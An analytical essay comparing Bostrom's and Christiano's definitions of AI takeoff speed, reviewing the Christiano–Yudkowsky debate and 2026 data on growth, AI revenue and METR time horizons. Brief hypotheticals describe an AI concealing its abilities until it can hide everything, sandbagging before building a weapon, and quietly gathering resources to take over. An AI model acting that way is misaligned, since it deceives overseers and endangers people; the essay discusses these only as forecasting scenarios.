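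The explosive growth would have to end long before 2070, because thirty years of monthly doublings would multiply output by about 10¹⁰⁸, far more than any physical economy could produce. But a later slowdown wouldn't change how Christiano's definition classifies this case, since that depends on what happened before the first one-year doubling.

A thirty-year wait for superintelligence is harder to defend. An economy full of robot workers could devote an enormous amount of labor to AI research, so the wait would last that long only if new ideas became much harder to find. Hanson estimates that ordinary AI would need ten doublings of output to reach human level, which would take ten months if output doubled monthly.

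### How short timelines affect the verdict

In December 2024, Kokotajlo argued that takeoff was increasingly likely to be fast under Christiano's criterion because powerful AI seemed to be getting closer. He expected world output to double within a year or less once superintelligence existed. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker AI has little time to spread through the economy and double it first.

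Suppose world output grows 3% a year until the end of 2026. The growth needed after that for a slow takeoff depends on when the first one-year doubling begins:

| First one-year doubling begins at the start of | Yearly growth needed from the start of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 83% |
| 2029 | 37% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2031 | 19% |

If the start is in 2029, for example, the relevant four years begin in 2025. Two of them have passed with ordinary growth, so output would have to grow 37% a year in the other two to double.

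Someone who moves their forecast of superintelligence from 2045 to 2029 may switch from "slow" to "fast" under Christiano's criterion without changing their mind about how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level. Bostrom's definition depends only on that speed, so their classification under it would not change.

In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano said he could easily imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before superintelligence. He thought people found this difficult mainly if they couldn't imagine transformative AI arriving in the 2030s, the decade he considered most likely, rather than the 2020s.

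Kokotajlo's argument also assumes that superintelligence affects output quickly. If it arrived in 2029 but regulation and construction delayed the first one-year doubling until 2033, output would have four more years to double. Takeoff could then be slow under the GDP-doubling definition despite the short timeline.

### When the verdicts coincide

The table gives the verdicts for all the cases, with output growth measured over the four years before the first one-year doubling.

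| Case | From human level to superintelligence | Bostrom's verdict | Earlier output growth | Christiano's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Gradual on both measures | 25 years | Slow | 2.8-fold | Slow |
| B. Sudden end | 2 days | Fast | 1.2-fold, if AI output doubles within a year | Fast, slow or none, depending on what counts as output |
| C. Long deployment lag | 9 months | Moderate | 1.1-fold | Fast |
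| D. Expensive AI | 4 years | Moderate | 2.4-fold | Slow |
| D, with sudden superintelligence | 3 days | Fast | 2.4-fold | Slow |
| E. Rapid growth without a leader | 2.5 or 6 years | Moderate | 2.3-fold | Slow |
| F. Superintelligence without explosive growth | 4 days | Fast | No one-year doubling | None |
| G. Explosive growth without superintelligence | 30 years | Slow | 1.35-fold | Fast |

A takeoff can be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's, as in case G, or the reverse, as in the altered version of case D.

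Output would follow capability closely only if companies adopted new AI within months and no essential task held production back for long. Developers would also have to release their best systems widely, at prices customers were willing to pay.

Even under these conditions, a takeoff could be fast by one definition and slow by the other, because Bostrom measures from human-level AI, while the four-year doubling may depend mostly on weaker AI. If weaker AI had already doubled the economy over four years, a jump from human level to superintelligence over a weekend would still be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. If human-level AI instead appeared suddenly and spread at once, output could grow explosively decades before superintelligence, which would be a fast takeoff for Christiano and a slow one for Bostrom.

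If AI progress were also about as gradual below human level as above it, and output eventually doubled in a year, the two definitions would agree on the extreme cases. A climb lasting decades would be slow under both, and one lasting days would be fast under both. For a climb of months or years, which Bostrom calls moderate, Christiano's classification would still depend on how quickly AI output grew. In his simple model, the boundary between slow and fast is roughly threefold growth a year.

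## How arguments slide from one definition to the other

Arguments about takeoff often start from what AI can do and end with what the economy will do, or the other way round. Since capability and output can follow very different paths, such an argument needs a further premise to connect them. It's easy to leave that premise out, because people use the words "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" under both definitions. Five arguments of this kind are common:

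| Starting point | Missing premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly worse AI will exist before superintelligence | It will exist years earlier, be almost as useful, and reach the whole economy | The economy will be transformed before superintelligence |
| The economy is growing at its usual rate | AI that was close to superhuman would already have raised growth | Superhuman AI is far off |
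| Takeoff will be slow in Christiano's sense | A slow takeoff starts late or lasts a long time | There is plenty of time to prepare |
| AI will jump from human level to superintelligence | Weaker AI will have had little economic effect before the jump | There will be no economic warning |
| Chatbots have improved gradually | Gradual improvement in AI makes output accelerate gradually | Takeoff will be slow in Christiano's sense |

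A missing premise may still be true, and there is something to be said for each of these.

### Slightly worse AI

Christiano's argument depends on two claims: that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI will itself transform the economy.

The second claim assumes that slightly worse AI is nearly as useful. Christiano believes this mainly because developers try to make AI as useful as they can. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, some company will probably make it while AI is still weak. That should leave few large gains for someone to discover all at once.

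Human evolution looks like a counterexample. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. It also happened quickly. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period are scaled to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans become about one year. An AI as clever as a chimpanzee probably couldn't double world output, so going from chimpanzee to human intelligence in a year would be a fast takeoff under Christiano's criterion. Alexander admits that the comparison is very forced.

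Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for individual reproductive success, not for technology, science or culture. An individual gains little from passing on what it knows, even if the group gains enormously. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could therefore go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Once it does, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only a very careless company would have left room for such a jump.

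Yudkowsky more or less granted that AI developers aim for general ability, whereas evolution did not. But he thought the human case still showed what is possible. A few genetic changes to an ape produced a brain that evolved to chip stone axes and outwit rivals but could also build nuclear power plants. If a small design change can open up so many fields, AI developers might find a similar change before weaker systems have doubled the economy.

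Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two claims. Ngo gave a 50% chance to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. The second claim could be false if people neglected even one such change.

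Culture may become useful quite suddenly, which is one reason to doubt the first claim. If an animal has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten copies on average. At 95%, it survives for about twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore double how long knowledge lasts, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

Against the second claim, Ngo points out that researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave the details of a modern AI to a training process, so they may not notice what is missing. They may even train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other skills follow, which would repeat evolution's mistake. And an idea that people discover late, when they have far more computing power to use it with, may produce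 a bigger jump than it would have earlier.

One point in Christiano's favor is that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so it can be valuable at work without being able to do a whole job, whereas a wild animal has to do everything it needs to survive. Ngo found Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### From technology to ability to impact

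Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay directly in September 2021. Yudkowsky's broader objection was that smooth progress in technology need not make AI's abilities grow smoothly, and that smooth growth in abilities need not have smooth effects on the world.

He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The reaction in such a pile depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If the factor is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 0.997, one neutron leads to about 333 neutrons in total, and at 0.999 it leads to about 1,000. If the factor rises by another 0.002, to 1.001, the total grows without limit, and the 10,000th generation is about 22,000 times as large as the first.

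Yudkowsky says an almost-critical nuclear pile did exist before the critical one, but only an hour earlier. He thinks recursive self-improvement could work similarly. If each improvement an AI makes leads to slightly less than one further improvement, progress soon stops, but if it leads to slightly more than one, progress keeps accelerating. In that case, AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it, but perhaps only a month before.

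Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the program the AI company DeepMind used to beat the best human Go players, contained only a small amount of new technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Ability may not rise in proportion to technology, so an earlier AI with 19 of a later AI's 20 crucial ideas won't necessarily have 95% of the later one's ability.

The step from ability to impact can be just as uneven. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, because people might still catch it. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day has little effect if approval takes far longer. AI that builds houses would run into the laws that already stop people from building them. Yudkowsky thought the economy gave little reward to ideas slightly better than existing ones, and large rewards only to those clever enough to get around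 regulation, as Bitcoin did.

Christiano replied that earlier systems could have done practically the same things as a world-ending AI. If that AI could make itself superintelligent in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have done it first. He applied the same reasoning to research, arguing that AI should overtake people as the main source of AI progress when it is about as fast as they are, not when it is already millions of times faster. He suggested that cultural evolution overtook biological evolution in the same way.

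This is a good argument against a sudden jump, but it doesn't guarantee an economic build-up. Christiano said that after AI first doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into one year. Unless output lagged far behind, an economic build-up would then require AI to do most of the work of doubling the world economy before it had doubled the speed of AI research.

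As for regulation, Christiano said that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment all left room for growth. Some governments might refuse to allow it, but he thought it unlikely that all would.

He answered the AlphaGo example by saying that jumps are easier in fields where people have spent little. A single programmer had often written a Go program alone before a large laboratory took over. He expected that by the time AI could transform the world, companies would have invested so much that most of the easy gains would be gone. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if annual spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

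Yudkowsky answered that a field can attract enormous investment while almost nobody invests in the right part of it. Many companies were spending billions on better software when a small team built AlphaGo, and the Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with all spending on transport. He used the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something important that people could know but few do. On Christiano's view, nobody could find a secret about AI that let them spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky accepted that powerful AI might come from an approach that was already attracting heavy investment, but he didn't think people should assume so.

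Christiano's replies are stronger on capability than on output. He conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later changed their minds. He also came to think that Yudkowsky did not expect a company to suddenly earn vast sums, even if it could suddenly end the world, because regulation and general sluggishness would limit profits. That left them with few clear disagreements about economic predictions. Yudkowsky suspected that the talk about GDP obscured a more important disagreement.

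### Judging AI by economic growth

Anyone who infers from ordinary economic growth that superhuman AI must be far off has to explain why deployment lag isn't hiding AI's abilities. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives the best defense of this inference. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, calls deployment lag "cope", an excuse for abilities the models lack. He argues that most jobs require judgment, knowledge of the situation and skills learned on the job, and that the tasks change from day to day. If AI systems really were like people on a server, he argues, companies would have every reason to adopt them quickly.

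That inference from small economic effects to missing abilities is reasonable, but it applies only to what AI lacks now, not to how long it will lack it. Patel himself expects human-like AI within a decade or two, and thinks most people underestimate how large a change it would be. If a developer built AI that could learn on the job, it could reach human level before economic statistics changed.

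Another defense is that economic success pays for better AI. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the greater economic impact attracts investment, and the investment produces still better AI. If only AI revenue could pay for superhuman AI, large revenues have to come first. But revenue that is large for a company can still be small relative to the world economy, and investors can pay in advance if they expect big profits.

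A related argument uses growth as the test of whether advanced AI exists. In February 2025, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella told Patel that AI companies' claims to have reached AGI were "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Tangermann reported in *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value* that Nadella's real benchmark was the world growing at 10%. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* puts growth in developed countries at about 2%.

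Nadella was asking whether AI creates real value, and growth is a sensible test of that. He didn't say that superhuman AI was far away. But anyone who used his benchmark to judge AI's abilities would still say AGI hadn't arrived even if a laboratory had a superintelligence that it used only for research. Growth of 10% a year also wouldn't be enough for a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, since output would take just over seven years to double.

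In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline for advanced economies is 4% to 5%. If they are right, fairly ordinary growth is weak evidence of how capable AI is.

Moll and Imas also discuss the reverse inference, from rapidly improving AI to rapidly growing output. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but Douglas's phrase includes no doubling time, so it doesn't specify a takeoff speed. Two doublings spread evenly over the decade would require growth of only 15% a year, and three would require 23%. At 15%, output would never double within four years, let alone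 one. At 23%, it would double in a little over three years, which could be the first stage of a slow takeoff.

An argument can avoid this problem by stating every step between capability and growth, so that critics can say which step seems wrong. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does this by using a model to project GDP, wages and employment from paths of AI capability up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth rises to 15% a year. Even at that rate, output would take about five years to double.

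### What "slow" leaves out

People who hear that takeoff will be slow may conclude that there is plenty of time. One reader of Raymond Arnold's (Raemon's) 2024 post on the term remarked that slow takeoff had become a reason for optimism, because people could fix problems as AI gradually became more powerful. The conclusion that there is plenty of time is partly correct under Bostrom's definition, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People make a mistake when they apply that timescale to Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff.

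Christiano's remark that a slower takeoff means AI matters sooner is confusing because it depends on which date one holds fixed. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040 in two futures. In the slow one, AI is already transforming the economy in 2034, while in the fast one it has little effect until 2040. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out that on a graph of AI's impact, the slow curve is above the fast one until they meet. Yudkowsky thought the date of superintelligence would differ too. On the graph he considered correct, the slow curve starts to rise slightly before the fast one peaks, but peaks later. If superintelligence arrived in 2045 in the slow future and 2035 in the fast one, AI would have its largest effects later in the slow future, even if its first large effects came in 2034.

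In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Arnold complained that people were still using "slow" in this way seven years on. He thought the term had wasted a lot of time in arguments, and he worried that policymakers who were just starting to follow the subject would take it to mean that AI was far away. Besides "smooth" and "sharp", he would also have accepted "soft" and "hard". He thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" were accurate enough, but doubted that people would keep using words with so many syllables.

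Some readers replied that "smooth" had problems too. One cared most about the time between the first AI that could transform the world and AI that was superhuman at nearly everything. Suppose training the first takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations and training the second takes 10³⁴. A developer that steadily increased its computing power might get from one to the other in a year, so progress would be smooth but the time available would be short. Another reader thought that a "smooth" takeoff might still feel abrupt to ordinary people. A third noted that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others, and preferred to name a starting point, an end point and the number of years between them.

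"Smooth" and "sharp" still suit Christiano's criterion, but they are less helpful for Bostrom's definition, which depends only on how long takeoff takes, so a number would be enough.

A takeoff can also be slow even if powerful AI arrives within a few years. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early than if it comes late, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. According to the essay, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says just "slow takeoff", so listeners have to work out whether he means gradual, lengthy or both.

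In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a newer version of the confusion. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI risk now expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. She prefers to measure takeoff by what AI brings about, such as progress in physical technology. Suppose AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics will then make in each calendar year. People worried about AI risk and skeptics might both say that takeoff will be slow. The worried group may mean that this AI will lead to an unrecognizable world within several years, while many skeptics expect it to make research only modestly faster.

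### Sudden jumps and economic warning

Yudkowsky expects AI capability to jump without any earlier warning in the economy. But the jump alone doesn't imply the lack of warning, because weaker AI might already have transformed the economy. He also has to explain why weaker AI would have had so little effect.

One possible reason is that the AI hides its abilities. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 200, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 before it can build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to hide its abilities for a year. During that year, the economy would grow more slowly than the AI could make it grow, and then the AI would suddenly stop holding back. Another reason is that research prototypes are often far ahead of products. Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to be a prototype, so the economy would still be using much weaker systems.

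Time may be a more important reason. One reader who replied to Arnold considered a future in which superintelligence comes soon, software alone drives the intelligence explosion and nobody deliberately slows it down. The reader did not expect world growth to reach 25% a year before AI was very superhuman, partly because there would be too little computing power to run AI throughout the economy. Even a smooth climb in capability, without a jump, could finish before companies had put enough AI to work.

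Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise argues that AI could take over before GDP accelerates. Several of its reasons, such as long deployment lags and expensive AI, apply whether or not capability jumps. Whether there is an economic warning therefore depends more on how long weaker AI has to spread than on how suddenly the last improvement comes.

Warning could also come from sources other than output. In 2021, Christiano expected huge spending on automating AI research before the end of takeoff. Yudkowsky thought bureaucratic obstacles could keep such spending from adding much to GDP beyond the spending itself. Even on his view, people who followed AI companies' budgets might see signs of takeoff that didn't show up in world GDP growth.

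### What gradual progress in chatbots shows

In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to *David Sacks is correct* (2025), those narratives depended on a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and become superintelligent. Sacks instead saw that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and were developing different strengths, while companies kept overtaking one another. He granted that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

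These observations are good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead by then. They don't show much about takeoff under Bostrom's definition, which begins only when AI reaches human level. Several companies could stay level with one another until one of them automated AI research. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized White House officials who treated the idea that AGI would arrive soon as disproven. He compared this to hearing a warning about Covid in November 2019 and calling it a false alarm in February 2020 because no one you knew had caught it.

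Gradual progress is even weaker evidence for a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. A benchmark score that rises by the same amount every year doesn't show at which score AI will become economically transformative. Gradual progress may even be evidence for a fast takeoff. If developers release a better model every few months and companies need years to reorganize around each one, AI could become superhuman before output has time to double.

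Still, gradual improvement is some evidence against the idea that AI will be nearly useless until it passes a threshold. Christiano predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would start out poor, become slightly less poor, and significantly speed up programming before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky's view was harder to test, because he said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

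Suppose Christiano's view implies a 90% chance that coding assistants improve gradually, and Yudkowsky's implies 45%. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should, after seeing gradual improvement, think Christiano's twice as likely as Yudkowsky's. But this comparison is about how AI becomes useful. The person's confidence in a four-year GDP doubling should rise by less, because the doubling also depends on adoption, regulation and how soon superintelligence arrives.

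Christiano complained that someone whose view allowed nearly any result shouldn't claim credit when a surprising one occurs. His own side shouldn't claim credit either if it counts every modestly better chatbot as progress towards a four-year doubling.

### The discussion of Dourado's argument

*Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* summarizes the economist's argument that AI may do little for economic growth because technology isn't what holds back the largest industries. In housing, energy and transport, the main obstacles are laws and politics. In health, the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. AI could transform the media, but they make up only about 2% of the world economy.

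Dourado recalls watching an online video in the late 1990s at about one frame per second and deciding that online video would never work. He was completely wrong, but he thinks he would have been right if he had said only that online video wouldn't contribute meaningfully to economic growth.

The summary's writer found Dourado's argument persuasive and became more skeptical of Christiano's continuous takeoff and more open to a discontinuous one. A reader pointed out that the argument concerns AI's effect on the economy, not how quickly AI's abilities will grow. It therefore counts against a slow takeoff only if that takeoff has large economic effects.

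A reply then quoted Christiano's criterion, under which a slow takeoff has large economic effects by definition. The reader realized they had taken "takeoff" to mean the growth of AI's abilities around human level, and asked whether that had a separate term. The summary's writer clarified that AI's abilities might still grow slowly, but its impact was more likely to be sudden. Once they had separated the two meanings, little disagreement remained.

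Another participant called Dourado's argument a restatement of Yudkowsky's position. Both agree that regulation could prevent AI from transforming the economy. Dourado concludes that AI may disappoint people who expect rapid growth, while Yudkowsky concludes that the economy may look normal until an AI powerful enough to ignore regulation ends the world. Their shared premise makes it less likely that AI will disrupt the economy before it becomes dangerous, but it doesn't make dangerous AI less likely.

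The premise is open to challenge. One comment noted that many growth models predict explosive growth if machines can replace human labor. Another participant thought countries that adopted AI could grow so quickly that others would relax their rules to keep up. That could happen if a few countries allowed rapid growth first, but until then the others would have no example to follow.

### Asking which comes first

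The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is clearer when framed as one about the order of events. Christiano thinks AI will probably transform the economy before any AI can act decisively on its own, for instance by taking control of the world or building machines that people can't stop. Yudkowsky thinks the economy need not change first, since a sufficiently capable AI could act quickly or gather resources without attracting attention.

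They can both answer this question without agreeing on what "slow" or "human-level" means. It also brings out the premise missing from the argument about slightly worse AI, which is that the weaker AI arrives early enough to transform the economy first. Suppose AI that could double the world economy appears in 2030, and AI that could act decisively appears in 2035. If companies need three years to put the first AI into use, and output then takes four years to double, the economy isn't transformed until 2037. The weaker AI still comes first, as Christiano's reasoning suggests it should, but its economic effects come two years too late. With no deployment lag, output would double by 2034, a year before the second AI appears. Both sides can then argue about particular numbers, such as the five years between the two systems or the three years of lag.

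People may not know when an AI becomes able to act decisively, because it might hide its abilities or its developers might never test for them. That ability also depends on the state of the world. An AI that could do little in an economy run by people might be able to seize control of an economy full of robots, so economic transformation could itself make AI dangerous sooner.

The order of the two events also doesn't show how far apart they are. If the economy is transformed first, the dangerous AI could follow a month or twenty years later. One of Arnold's readers suggested measuring a different interval, from when senior government officials realize that AGI and superintelligence are coming to when a group of AI systems could take over if they wanted to. Officials might notice long before output accelerates, or ignore several years of extraordinary growth.

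## What economic and capability measurements show so far

By late 2026, AI was improving quickly and had begun to speed up AI research, but the world economy was still growing at its usual rate.

### World growth

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow 3.1% that year, after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026) gives the forecast for 2027 as 3.4%. If both forecasts are right, output will grow about 10% in total from 2025 through 2027, whereas doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

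AI could be raising growth even when overall growth looks ordinary. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes an average oil price of about $96 a barrel in 2026, nearly 41% higher than the year before, according to ABC News. The IMF thinks the AI boom is offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas, so growth would presumably have been lower without it. The IMF also assumes that the boom will moderate, so its forecasts are not independent evidence that it will.

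AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small in the United States, where much of the investment takes place. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate GDP without the data center boom. He found that the construction had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. These increases in the level of GDP built up over about two years, so the addition to yearly growth is smaller.

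The effect is small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Data center spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imports. Christiano's measure uses world output, which includes equipment made abroad, so Furman's figure may understate the effect on that measure. But even the whole 1.3%, roughly $440 billion a year, is less than half a percent of world output. If spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, Furman's model projects a gain in US GDP of only about 0.7% by the end of 2028.

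Furman left out any gains from using AI, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, are similarly cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and they suspect that the recent rise in US productivity growth has older causes. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Brynjolfsson is more optimistic and points to a doubling of US productivity growth in 2025. Even if he is right, the doubling adds only a percentage point or two to annual growth.

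### AI revenue and the threefold boundary

Revenue gives a more direct view of AI's own output. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, tracked the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. They used run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year:

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
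| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.5-fold (7.5-fold at a yearly rate) |

The generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, which You and Bye describe as about a thousandth of the world economy. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano had guessed that AI revenue was in the billions and growing perhaps two- to fourfold a year. Growth was within that range in 2024 but has been above it since.

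It has also exceeded the roughly threefold boundary between slow and fast takeoff in Christiano's simple model. But what matters in that model is how fast AI output grows once it is large enough to affect world output noticeably, and it is still far too small for that. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue measures AI output, that this output was a thousandth of human output in August 2026, and that human output stays constant. The verdict then depends on the growth rate that AI sustains from now on:

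| Yearly growth in AI output | First one-year doubling of world output begins | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | End of 2034 | 2.9-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | Late 2032 | 1.98-fold | Fast, but only just |
| 3.4-fold | Start of 2032 | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| 4.7-fold | Mid-2030 | 1.4-fold | Fast |
| 7.5-fold | Early 2029 | 1.2-fold | Fast |

If AI kept up its 2025 growth rate, takeoff would clearly be fast. If growth fell to 2.5-fold within the next few years, takeoff would probably be slow. In a similar extrapolation by You and Bye, AI revenue triples each year and matches today's world economy in about six years, but they don't consider this a reasonable forecast.

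Revenue is also a poor measure of output because it counts some sales more than once. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI coding tool, the tool's seller pays Anthropic $60 for the underlying model, and Anthropic pays a cloud provider $40 for computing. The three companies report $200 in total revenue but add at most $100 to GDP, which counts only value added (a company's revenue minus what it buys from others).

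Accounting differences make OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues harder to compare. When customers buy AI through a cloud platform, OpenAI reports only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic reports all of it. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030. Together, the two companies burn more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training.

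Revenue can also understate what AI produces. It leaves out AI that developers use for their own research and any output customers gain beyond what they pay. If a company pays $1,000 for AI that helps its staff produce another $5,000 of goods, the developer's revenue includes only a fifth of the gain.

Very fast growth at one company may not last, especially if part of it comes from competitors. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, but Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI and then overtaking it. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold, but only if Anthropic can keep growing that quickly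 with fewer customers left to win from competitors.

There are signs that AI companies can't sustain their revenue growth. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026, as Fortune reported, showed that revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. That is still 4.7-fold at a yearly rate, well above the boundary. OpenAI expected slower growth. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* reported that the company projected revenue growth of 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. Epoch AI found no company whose revenue had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. By August 2026, OpenAI's run rate was already above $40 billion, compared with the roughly $30 billion it had projected for the year.

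You and Bye think the burst of growth in 2026 may have happened because coding agents (AI systems that write software with little supervision) became good enough that many companies started paying for them at about the same time. ChatGPT caused a similar burst in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Whether revenue keeps growing this fast may depend on how many such thresholds AI has yet to cross.

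### Benchmarks, proofs and task lengths

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. The index helps compare the pace of progress at different times, but no score on it corresponds to human-level AI, so it can't show when takeoff begins under Bostrom's definition.

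A high score on the index doesn't mean a model can work as well as a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff, not even Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores.

In mathematics, AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Carollo and colleagues mention the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. A result like this shows that AI can exceed the best human work in at least part of a field. It is weaker evidence of what AI can do in work where answers can't be checked as decisively, and a proof adds almost nothing to GDP when it appears.

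METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates AIs by the length of the tasks they can complete. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do software tasks at which the AI succeeds in half of its attempts. An AI with a 40-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 40 hours, however long the AI itself takes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. If that rate continued, task length would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

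The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date of any given milestone by about four months.

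However, equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally impressive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. An AI's horizon could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

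A bigger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that need more judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder for skills such as choosing a research direction.

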